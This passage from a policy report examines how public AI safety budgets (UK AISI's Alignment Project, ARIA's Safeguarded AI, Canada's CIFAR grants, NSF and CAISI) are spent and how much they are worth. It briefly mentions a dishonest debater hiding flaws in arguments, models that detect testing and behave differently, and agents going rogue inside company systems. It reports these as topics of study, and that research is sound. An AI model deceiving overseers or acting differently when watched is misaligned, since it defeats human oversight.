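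The public share of this £27 million is below £21.4 million, and possibly well below it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are also backers, as are several philanthropic funds and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The original package also included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT.

People who already worked on AI safety wrote most of the questions in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025), which names the writers of each part. They include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, on cognitive science, Joseph Bloom on interpretability, and Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton on several other subjects. Simon Marshall wrote the parts on cryptography and computational complexity, and Cecilia Wood wrote the one on economics and game theory. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is one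 of the project's seven advisers, co-wrote the part on AI control.

The institute's alignment team described its approach in a post, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*. The team starts with a method proposed in the safety field, sketches the argument a developer would need to make to show that the proposed method was safe, and looks for gaps. It then tries to restate each gap as a problem that researchers in an established discipline would recognise, and pays them to work on it.

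Debate is the team's main example. Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to train honest AI systems, by having two of them argue while a judge picks the winner. To rely on debate, a developer would have to show four things:

1. The training taught the systems to play the game well.
2. Playing well means giving correct answers.
3. The systems will behave in much the same way after release.
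4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The second claim has a known gap. A dishonest debater can quickly build an argument with a hidden flaw that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to find. Put this way, the problem is about how much computation it takes to build such an argument and to find its flaw, so complexity theorists can work on it without accepting any view about the dangers of AI.

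The awards show the same mixture. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another of the project's advisers, is building an AI system intended to be safe by design. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. The grants probably drew the economists and the Stanford team from other work, as the alignment team had hoped.

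The programme goes beyond what philanthropists already fund. Hilton says the team deliberately chose areas that the safety community underrates, and an outside reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, found the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". But the problems the programme is meant to solve come from the AI safety field. This is good evidence that the field set the agenda, but much weaker evidence that lobbying did, because most of these authors influenced the questions by working for the institute.

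The money has been less dependable than the agenda. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* had closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. The institute as a whole isn't short of money. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026. An institute's budget can therefore grow while the particular work a donor cares about is paused.

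### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives individual programme directors large budgets and wide discretion. One of them, David "davidad" Dalrymple, designed Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million to spend from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, or about £17 million a year.

Dalrymple originally planned a "gatekeeper". People would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and specify which outcomes were acceptable. An AI system would propose how to run the grid and supply a proof that the risk of an unacceptable outcome was below a set limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the proposal. Dalrymple hoped that demonstrations of this system would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

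This aim came directly from the AI safety field. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says Dalrymple spent five years developing his idea of how mathematics could guarantee trustworthy AI. Nora Ammann, who helped him run the programme and has since replaced him as director, had worked on the risks of advanced AI for nearly a decade and founded a research group in the field. The methods are older and mostly academic. They come from formal verification, which uses proofs to show that software meets its specification, and from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics that Dalrymple and Ammann use to combine different kinds of model.

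In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. It had planned to give £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, to a single non-profit that would develop AI systems able to use the new tools. By then Dalrymple expected commercial models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought ARIA would probably find no team worth funding. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) he recalls mentioning this to Ammann and the agency's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

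ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and narrowed the applications, dropping a planned second phase on physical systems such as energy networks and making cybersecurity the priority. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, gives a technical reason for the change and a political one, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient instead. In its current call, the programme seeks teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of security, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break in.

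A donor who mainly fears losing control of AI might value the new version less, because secure software would make it harder for a rogue system to spread but would not make the system safer. Other donors might prefer the new version, because AI-assisted hacking is already happening and few governments seemed likely to adopt gatekeepers. In either case, the relevant share of the £59 million changed more than a year after the money was committed, and the safety researchers who had set the original agenda made the change. Having allies in charge didn't keep the programme on its original course, and changing course was probably right given how quickly AI was advancing.

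### Canada's research programme

The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds research through CIFAR, a Toronto organisation that supports academic research. (The American CAISI is not connected with this programme.) The research budget is C$27 million, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). The programme's directors are two academics, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot and the law professor Catherine Régis. Lowey reports that they intended to begin with known and emerging risks, leaving aside the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. CIFAR describes a broader programme that covers both short-term and long-term risks of the most advanced systems.

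Its grants show what this has meant in practice:

| Announced | Grants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 projects at C$100,000 | Misinformation, privacy, foreign interference, autonomous systems, the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions |
| November 2025 | 2 networks at C$700,000 | Bias against dialects; AI-generated evidence in court |
| February 2026 | 4 projects at C$165,000 | AI alignment, as part of UK AISI's Alignment Project |
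| March 2026 | 8 projects sharing over C$1 million | Indigenous data, AI in the professions, threats to democracy |

These come to a little over C$4 million, about 15 per cent of the budget. The four alignment projects received C$660,000, roughly a sixth of the C$4 million. Some of the first ten projects were also close to the safety field's interests. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* mentions Bengio's work on what drives the decisions of language models, and another project on aligning AI with human values. The share that went to work close to the field's interests is therefore more than a sixth, but it may be no more than a third.

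For the last set of grants, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited only projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, so the research questions would almost certainly come from those fields. A mathematician with an idea about debate could have joined a project but not led one. The rule made sense if the aim was to understand how AI affects courts or elections, and those harms are real. But someone who had campaigned for the institute because they feared losing control of AI would have seen these grants go mostly to other people's priorities.

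The alignment grants are the exception, and their questions came from outside Canada. CIFAR (2026) describes the grants as drawing on game theory, statistics and physics, which matches the British agenda. They are also easy to count twice, because CIFAR backs the Alignment Project and both countries' announcements include its contribution.

### Singapore's institute

Singapore's government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, with S$50 million for research on subjects such as sharing data without exposing private information. In 2024 it designated the centre, led by the computer scientist Lam Kwok Yan, as the national AI safety institute.

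The centre's original questions came from the agencies that funded it and from academic work on privacy and security. The S$50 million came before the campaigns for AI safety institutes, so it wasn't a response to them. The safety field has had more influence since then. In 2025 Singapore hosted a conference that drew up international priorities for AI safety research, with participants from several safety organisations as well as companies and other governments' institutes. These priorities may affect later grants, but the centre isn't obliged to fund any of them.

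### Research the military wanted anyway

DARPA has paid for related research without much apparent help from AI safety advocates. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, used formal verification to protect military vehicles from hackers. One component was seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that controls what all other software can do. Ammann writes that such components, running on real systems including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by hired experts. But each proof took a lot of skilled work, and the work required grew faster than the size of the software.

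Safeguarded AI now treats HACMS, which was not an AI programme, as proof that its own approach can work, with AI doing the laborious part. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has become ARIA's chief executive. Assured Autonomy, the 2017 programme whose vocabulary resembles NSF's, was closer to AI safety than HACMS because it dealt with vehicles and machines that learn.

The evidence that advocates had little part in these programmes is circumstantial. In 2012 AI safety was a tiny field with hardly any presence in Washington, and the Pentagon had its own obvious reasons to want drones that nobody could hijack and learning systems that don't crash. If advocates did have little part, the government would have funded some safety research without any campaign. For advocates of research on robots and vehicles, this lowers both the change in probability and the additional share. It matters less for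 research on debate, or on AI systems that deceive their developers, because that research has fewer obvious customers.

### Who writes the questions

In these cases, the safety field had the most influence when its members worked inside the agency. At UK AISI and ARIA, they wrote the questions and, at least at UK AISI, helped applicants shape their answers. At NSF, the supporters negotiated the subject and paid a quarter of the cost, but the agency wrote the requirements and picked the winners. Most of the money went to established lines of engineering research. The comparison is imperfect because the British programmes are newer, and language models were a far more obvious subject for a safety project by 2025 than when NSF's first applicants wrote their proposals in early 2023.

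Winning a larger budget and hiring the people who will spend it are therefore partly separate achievements. An advocate could win $10 million for an agency with no staff from AI safety, and the agency could spend most of it on robotics. Hiring from the field also means that each researcher who leaves to write calls for proposals stops doing research. This is probably a good trade for a programme the size of the Alignment Project, where a dozen or so authors influenced how £27 million was spent, but it might not be for a $1 million programme.

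The table ranks nothing, and its sums cover different periods.

| Programme | Money | Who set the questions | Where the questions came from | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy; now closed | NSF, after negotiating with AI safety supporters | Partly the safety field, but mostly robotics and control engineering | Wording of the call; subjects of the first 11 awards |
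| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million, public and private; no second round expected in 2026 | Hilton, Irving, Pfau and colleagues | The safety field, restated for other disciplines | Named authors; the alignment team's account of its method |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million to the end of 2027 | Dalrymple, then Ammann | The safety field's aims, with methods from formal verification and category theory | The directors' backgrounds; the original and revised plans |
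| Canadian AI Safety Institute research programme | C$27 million | Papernot and Régis, through CIFAR | Mostly existing academic fields; UK AISI for the alignment grants | Eligibility rules; subjects of the grants |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50 million from 2022 | Government agencies and Lam's centre | Research on privacy and security | The centre predates its role as a safety institute |
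| HACMS (US defence) | Part of DARPA's budget, with no AI safety label | Fisher and DARPA | Military needs and formal verification | Its date and purpose |

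## What budgets labelled AI safety pay for

NSF's first 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards were few enough to sort by hand. Most public money for AI research is spread across thousands of awards, many from programmes with no safety label, so estimating the relevant share (q) of a larger budget requires an audit.

### How to audit a budget

1. Define the category in writing before reading any awards.
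2. Obtain a list of all the awards, with amounts.
3. Draw a random sample if the list is too long to read.
4. Classify each award in the sample by its main aim.
5. Weight the results by money.
6. Ask a second reader to classify the same awards, and measure how often the two agree.
7. Report the margin of error.

A list of what a budget pays for can be hard to get. According to *Spurring Science*, a study of American research grants by Georgetown University's CSET, agencies differ a lot in how they report grants. A grants database also leaves out what an agency spends on its own staff, which matters for a testing body like CAISI.

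A project's main aim isn't always clear either. NSF says in its summary of one Safe Learning-Enabled Systems award that the work will reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination, align AI with human values and build public trust. A reader could reasonably classify that project as robustness, fairness or alignment work.

Weighting awards by money can change the answer greatly. Suppose an agency makes nine awards of $0.5 million for privacy research and one of $5.5 million for a robustness institute. Robustness gets 10 per cent of the awards but 55 per cent of the money. A sample of one award in ten would probably miss the institute, so a careful auditor reads all the very large awards and samples the rest.

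Two readers can appear to agree more than they do. Suppose each reads 100 abstracts and marks 12 as safety research, but only six abstracts are on both lists. They still agree on 88 of the 100, because they both rejected 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 12 abstracts at random would agree about 79 per cent of the time, so kappa here is (0.88 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.43. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

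Mistakes in classifying awards distort the estimate most when few awards are relevant. If 2 per cent of equal-sized awards are relevant, a reader who misses a fifth of the relevant ones and wrongly accepts a twentieth of the rest will report that 6.5 per cent are relevant.

### Five years of NSF computing grants

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* follows most of these steps for the NSF directorate that funds computing research. Its auditors searched NSF's database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found about 1,000 awards for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. They picked 100 at random from each year and read the titles and abstracts of all 500. They discarded the awards that weren't about AI and labelled each of the rest with a main aim, and sometimes a second and third. Four of the possible aims counted as "trustworthy AI". The others were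 making AI more capable and applying existing AI to another subject.

| Main aim | What it covers | Share of AI grant money |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Systems that stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions or under attack | about 6% a year |
| Interpretability | Explaining how a model reaches its decisions | about 2% a year |
| Fairness | Removing harmful biases from models | about 2% a year |
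| Privacy | Training models without exposing personal data | under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All four | | usually 10% to 15% a year |

The auditors found no overall trend. The share over the five years was higher, at about 18 per cent, when they also counted projects with a trustworthy second or third aim.

NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI spent only about $20 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of the nearly $800 million the agency spent on AI. So most of the trustworthy AI research was probably in ordinary programmes, and an auditor who counted only labelled programmes would have missed it.

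Relying on abstracts could have led the auditors to count too few safety projects or too many. Some projects have safety aims that appear only in the full application, which NSF doesn't publish. Other applicants may have mentioned trustworthiness because NSF's strategy favoured it. The Federation of American Scientists doesn't describe a test of agreement between readers, but it published its sample with the classifications, so anyone can repeat the sorting.

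### How precise the estimate is

The federation asks readers to treat its figures cautiously, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose 60 of the 100 awards sampled in a year were about AI (an assumption), and 12 per cent of those were about trustworthy AI. The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 60) ≈ 0.08

The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 20 per cent. This range assumes that every award is the same size. If the standard deviation of award sizes were as large as the average award, the 60 awards would give an estimate only as precise as 30 equal ones would, and the margin of error would grow from about 8 to about 12 percentage points.

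All five years together would provide 300 AI awards, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for awards of equal size and 5 for awards of unequal size. The five-year average is therefore a reasonable estimate, but differences between single years mean very little, because sampling error could hide even a doubling of the true share from 10 to 20 per cent. The lack of a visible trend is therefore weak evidence that NSF ignored its own strategy.

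The rise in privacy research is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on so few awards. With 60 AI awards of similar size each year, it is a rise from no privacy awards, or perhaps one small one, to about four. If the true share had not changed, four privacy awards across the two years' samples would all fall in the later year about 6 per cent of the time.

### If only advanced general models count

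Someone who fears catastrophic risks from advanced AI would count far fewer of these awards as AI safety. The audit doesn't separate research on general-purpose models from research on other AI, and its examples of what fits its categories include a program that ranks résumés and a model that classifies images. The last of the five fiscal years ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few applicants could have had such systems in mind.

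Robustness and interpretability, the two closest subjects, together received about 8 per cent of the AI money. If a quarter of that work concerned advanced general models or would carry over to them (an invented fraction), the relevant share would be 2 per cent. That is about six awards in a sample of 300, so the 2 per cent figure would have a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Reclassifying a few doubtful awards could double or halve the estimate.

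These figures are shares of all AI research money. Advocates who win a budget reserved for trustworthy AI need to know what share of that budget goes to the work they care about. The table gives both shares, assuming that trustworthy AI makes up 12 per cent of all AI research money and that an agency would divide a reserved budget as NSF divided its grants.

| What counts as relevant | Share of all AI research money | Share of a budget reserved for trustworthy AI |
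|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | 12% | 100% |
| Robustness and interpretability | 8% | 67% |
| A quarter of robustness and interpretability (illustrative) | 2% | 17% |

In the cautious case used earlier to illustrate the multiplier, a relevant public dollar was worth 0.4 philanthropic safety dollars and a dollar of displaced spending was worth 0.05. The campaign therefore does net good only if the relevant share exceeds 12.5 per cent. A reserved budget with a relevant share of 17 per cent is barely above that threshold. A general increase in AI research funding with a relevant share of 2 per cent does net harm, even if a relevant public dollar is worth as much as a philanthropic one.

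### What has changed at NSF

NSF now makes far fewer awards. AAU, which represents American research universities, reports that NSF made about 8,650 in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985 and about a quarter below the average for the previous four years. Partway through fiscal 2026, NSF had made 2,179, compared with 3,744 by the same point a year earlier. The awards it still makes may cover a different mix of subjects than before.

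An audit of the computing directorate alone would also cover a shrinking share of NSF's AI funding. The directorate had 54 per cent of that funding in fiscal 2024 but 43 per cent in the request for 2026, according to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. NSF divides its AI funding by directorate and has no budget line for safety.

NSF could probably produce a better breakdown cheaply. Its inventory of AI tools (NSF 2025) lists a language model that its computing directorate uses to sort proposals by budget topic. If NSF added AI safety as a topic and checked the model's classifications against those of human readers, it could publish an annual figure that covers all its proposals and so has no sampling error.

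### How federal reports count safety

The broadest official figures come from NITRD, the programme that coordinates computing research across federal agencies. Its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the White House's fiscal 2026 request for AI research at just over $2.8 billion, made up of $1,834.0 million for work mainly about AI and $988.8 million for AI work within other subjects, such as robotics and data management. One of the six priorities for AI research, "Security and resilience of AI systems", includes making systems easier to interpret, control and steer, but none of the six has a dollar figure.

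NITRD's categories would make safety spending hard to add up anyway. According to NITRD's budget page, agencies report research on flaws in an AI system's goals under AI, research on robots under robotics, and general cybersecurity research under another heading. A project to stop a robot from injuring people might therefore fall outside the main AI total. The total for AI within other subjects is also a poor place to look for safety research, since 58 per cent of it belongs to the National Institutes of Health.

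The totals vary with the counting method. For the same 2026 request, NITRD's tables list $516.7 million for AI research at NSF, while NSF's own figure is $655.2 million, which it says may overlap with other topics.

NITRD's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024) sorts programmes by purpose but gives no funding amounts. It lists 17 under the heading "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems", including an assurance framework for an autonomous Apache helicopter, tests of software that recognises military targets, a centre for research on automated road vehicles, and protection of aircraft from false GPS signals. Roughly half of the 17 concern vehicles, aircraft, weapons or other autonomous machines. Only one entry, a NIST framework for secure software development, explicitly mentions foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

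Some of the work closest to the concerns of AI safety advocates is listed under other headings, so an analyst who counted only the safety heading would miss it but include the helicopter. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) is listed under both ethical, legal and societal implications and partnerships. NIST's guidelines for testing foundation models with simulated attacks are under shared datasets and testing environments. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems isn't among the 17 either.

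The headings also change with the administration. By 2026 "safety and security" had become "security and resilience", and ethical, legal and societal implications were no longer a separate priority. If agencies published a comparison of spending under the old and new headings, it could show a large change even though the researchers were still doing the same work.

### What UK AISI discloses

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose annual report covers it. In DSIT (2026), the permanent secretary says that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has over 100 technical staff. These figures don't show how it divides its money between, for example, alignment research and testing whether models can help hackers.

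UK AISI's grants are easier to check because it published a full list of the 60 Alignment Project awardees. Some are easy to classify. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German AI research centre, reports that its grant will pay five full-time researchers for two years to study whether models can detect that someone is testing them. One of the field's central worries is that a model might behave well only during tests. Other grants are harder to classify, such as the one for economists studying what an AI system should remember or forget about its users.

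UK AISI has a separate programme for society's resilience to AI. Its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting critical infrastructure and systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport. This research could prevent serious accidents, but most of it probably wouldn't help anyone control a more capable AI.

If all of the Alignment Project's £27 million is relevant and none of a possible £4 million for the resilience grants is, the relevant share is 87 per cent. If only half of the alignment money is relevant, the share falls to 44 per cent. The first figure is more plausible because UK AISI assessed every alignment application for relevance, though by its own definition. Both figures leave out much of the institute's spending, since the two programmes total at most £31 million, including some private money,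 and the institute's budget for a single year is more than twice that.

### What counts as safety

The choice of definition affects these estimates more than sampling error does, and people disagree about it for good reasons.

Supporters of a broad definition of AI safety can point to harms that already happen. A biased hiring program can cause an applicant to be unfairly rejected, and a medical system can injure patients who differ from those it was developed for. NIST's description of trustworthy AI includes privacy, fairness and reliability as well as safety, so an agency that funds work on these subjects as trustworthy AI is doing what it said it would. The Federation of American Scientists argues that companies may have too little incentive to do much of this research.

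As with NSF's robotics awards, some of this work may also help with advanced systems. Methods for explaining why a model rejected a job applicant could help researchers develop ways to detect deception, and research on inputs that mislead image classifiers is related to the problem of users tricking chatbots into giving dangerous help.

The main reason to define AI safety narrowly is to keep promises to donors. Someone who pays for a campaign because they fear losing control of AI doesn't get what they wanted if the resulting budget goes to protecting medical records. Techniques that hide individuals' data during training do little to stop a system from pursuing goals that nobody intended. Governments or companies might also have paid for some robustness research without the campaign, and its methods may not work on much larger models.

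A broad definition can also help win the money. The 2024 coalition letter asking for more NIST funding might have lost some of its signatories if it had mentioned only catastrophic risks. But the extra support has to be large to make up for the smaller share of relevant spending. Suppose a narrow request has a relevant share of 0.8, and a campaign raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points. A broad request for the same sum has a relevant share of 0.3, and a campaign raises its chance by 20 points. If a relevant dollar is worth 1 and a dollar of displaced spending 0.05, the expected gain per dollar requested is 0.075 for the narrow request and 0.05 for the broad one. By this measure, the broad campaign does a third less good, even though it moves twice as much money on average.

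A leverage claim should mostly use the definition of AI safety that the advocates gave their donors. A group that raised money to fight discrimination can count fairness research in full, but one that raised money to prevent catastrophes should leave it out of q and can report it separately as a different kind of benefit.

That still leaves the factual question of how much ordinary research on robustness and interpretability carries over to advanced models. An auditor could investigate this by checking how often later research on the safety of advanced models used results from the NSF awards from 2018 to 2022. Citations would be a crude measure, but better than guessing from abstracts.

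### The range of relevant shares

When funding for AI research in general increases, the share of the increase relevant to a donor concerned about advanced AI is between 0.02 and 0.18. The upper figure counts every NSF project with even a partial focus on trustworthy AI, so the true share is probably well below it.

For an academic programme labelled safe or trustworthy AI, the share of the budget that pays for safety work is plausibly about 0.15 to 0.75. The lower end counts a quarter of robustness and interpretability research as safety work, and the upper end counts all of it in a year with little privacy research. Between a sixth and a third of Canada's grants went to work close to the safety field's interests, which suggests a share in the lower half of the range. For UK AISI's grants, the range is about 0.45 to 0.9.

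The relevant share of 0.5 in the earlier cautious case is therefore generous for an ordinary academic programme. Changing only that share, to 0.3, lowers the multiplier from 0.15 to 0.07.

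## What a government safety dollar buys compared with a philanthropic one

Even when public money pays for relevant work, each dollar may achieve more or less than a dollar from a philanthropic AI safety funder. The relative value (r) in the multiplier formula is the ratio between the two. It is easy to confuse with the relevant share (q), and an analyst who lowers both for the same problem counts it twice. If CAISI spends part of its budget comparing Chinese models with American ones, a donor worried about humans losing control of AI would count that part as irrelevant, which lowers q. If CAISI runs a test that the donor wants but nobody outside government sees the results, the work is still relevant but each dollar achieves less, so r falls instead.

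Model testing is the best comparison because governments and charities both do it. The best-known charity that tests models is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in the United States. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves).

| | UK AISI | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
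| Money | £66 million in 2025–26 (about $88 million), then £60 million a year | about $15 million in fiscal 2026 | $8.2 million spent in 2024; about $15 million sought for 2026 |
| Staff | over 100 technical staff | 34 new posts requested for fiscal 2027 | 25 technical staff listed in late 2026 |
| Testing | more than 30 models by March 2026 | more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | five models in September to November 2025 |
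| Access | agreements with the main developers | unreleased models, often without safeguards; classified testing | some unreleased models, by invitation |

The British figures come from DSIT (2025), which planned enough money to "maintain current operations" until 2029–30. On top of its $10 million appropriation, CAISI received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years, so the Institute for Progress (IFP) puts its working budget at $15 million. METR's spending figure comes from the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

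UK AISI's annual budget is about five to eight times CAISI's, before counting the extra £120 million that ministers announced in October 2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) makes the gap look almost fifty times because it compares £360 million of government backing for UK AISI, which covers several years, with the $10 million that CAISI gets in one year.

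### Pay and hiring

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop reported that he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and said this required resources. A larger appropriation would pay for more posts, computing and contractors, but it wouldn't by itself raise the salary limit. In its costing, IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for a technical post, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. UK AISI pays everyone except its senior leaders up to £145,000, which is almost exactly the same. Many UK AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The New York Times.

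Non-profits can't match those packages either, and r compares government with non-profits, not with AI companies. METR's best-paid employee received about $268,000 in 2024, including money from a related organisation. That is over a third more than IFP's federal figure, but NIST can pay some senior specialists above the ordinary scale, and America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the highest federal pay at around $250,000. METR also has trouble hiring. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that finding excellent researchers was the main constraint on its work, and that fundraising limited recruitment because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

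Pay limits therefore probably lower r only moderately. Slow hiring and limits on the number of positions may lower it as much. According to Roll Call, the House bill to put CAISI into law would cap its number of "critical technical experts", and Representative Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap because nobody yet knew the right number. CAISI can get around some of these limits, for example by using guest researchers, whom NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites.

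### Overheads, delay and caution

University overheads can reduce how much research a public grant buys. Suppose, for illustration, that a university adds 50 per cent to the direct cost of a government project but only 10 per cent to a foundation's. A $1 million grant then pays for about $667,000 of research if it comes from the government and $909,000 if it comes from the foundation, so r is about 0.73 before any other difference. The National Institutes of Health made a similar comparison in 2025, when it tried to cap overheads at 15 per cent and argued that foundations paid much less than the government did. But foundation-funded projects also have overhead costs, such as electricity and accounting, and when a foundation pays less than its share, the university has to find the rest elsewhere.

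This argument is weaker for government bodies that do their own testing. IFP multiplies salaries by 1.8 to cover NIST's internal running costs, and METR's total spending in 2024 was about twice its wage bill. The ratios aren't fully comparable, since METR's includes outside contractors and NIST's doesn't, but there is no sign in them that METR has much lower overhead relative to wages.

Delay also depends on the kind of work. NSF's safety programme took a year to negotiate before researchers could apply, and the Alignment Project took seven months from launch to awards. A foundation can sometimes approve a grant in weeks. But a public institute with its own staff and an existing agreement can evidently move fast too. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities, UK AISI published test results within six days.

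Officials may also avoid research that sounds like science fiction. Canada's research directors initially set aside the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. METR, by contrast, has made loss of control its central subject. Its *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment with four leading companies of whether AI agents could go rogue inside the companies' own systems. Some public agencies are less cautious. UK AISI also studies whether models recognise tests and behave differently during them, and it paid outside researchers to work on alignment.

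### Changes of mission

CAISI's recent history is the strongest evidence against a high r. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he complained that governments had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A NIST (2026) presentation lists CAISI's five focus areas as of March 2026. Two concern the adoption of American AI and one concerns competition with China. The other two, secure deployment and protection from adversaries, are closer to safety, but none of the five mentions losing control of AI.

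The name change did less damage than some people expected. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI kept testing models. Its leadership was less stable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, reportedly lost the director's job after four days in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily.

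In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal attributed this to unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to measure models' hacking abilities in a classified process. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible.

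The halt was neither immediate nor complete, since CAISI released an assessment of a Chinese model on 16 June, according to NIST. But by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration had also renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. That is possible, but its budget doesn't yet show a gain.

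Britain also changed its institute's mission. Ministers renamed it in February 2025 and focused it on security risks, including weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. The institute kept its funding and continued to publish. Foundations change their priorities too, but a donor who dislikes the new direction can support another charity the next year, whereas an advocate who has won a budget line can't move it to another agency.

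### Access, authority and permanence

A government testing body can get access that money alone can't buy. Developers often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI has evaluated advanced models that remain unreleased and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings. UK AISI was the only non-American government body to receive Mythos for safety testing.

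Charities sometimes get similar access to models. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, and OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, as it would have with CAISI. Classified information is harder for a charity to get. A tester may need knowledge that governments keep secret to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon would work. UK AISI employs people from the intelligence services, and other American agencies take part in CAISI's evaluations. The government's advantage is large for work on biological weapons and cyber-attacks, but probably smaller for research on why an AI system deceives its developers.

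Neither government body can force a company to change a model. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell its researchers how they train their systems. Its authority is informal. AISI's recruitment notice for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. A company that ignores the prime minister's advisers risks bad publicity, as it would if it ignored a charity, and may also encourage new laws.

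Britain's institute has more secure funding than America's. DSIT has planned UK AISI's budget to 2029–30, although it treats the figures as a guide and can move money between programmes. America's CAISI depends on an annual vote. METR relies on donors, but a large grant can also give a charity a few years of security. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, roughly twice what METR spent that year.

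### What the Mythos tests added

UK AISI's work on Mythos illustrates what scale and access can produce. The institute gave the model hacking challenges that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

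The testers then used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs to complete 32 steps to control the network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system.

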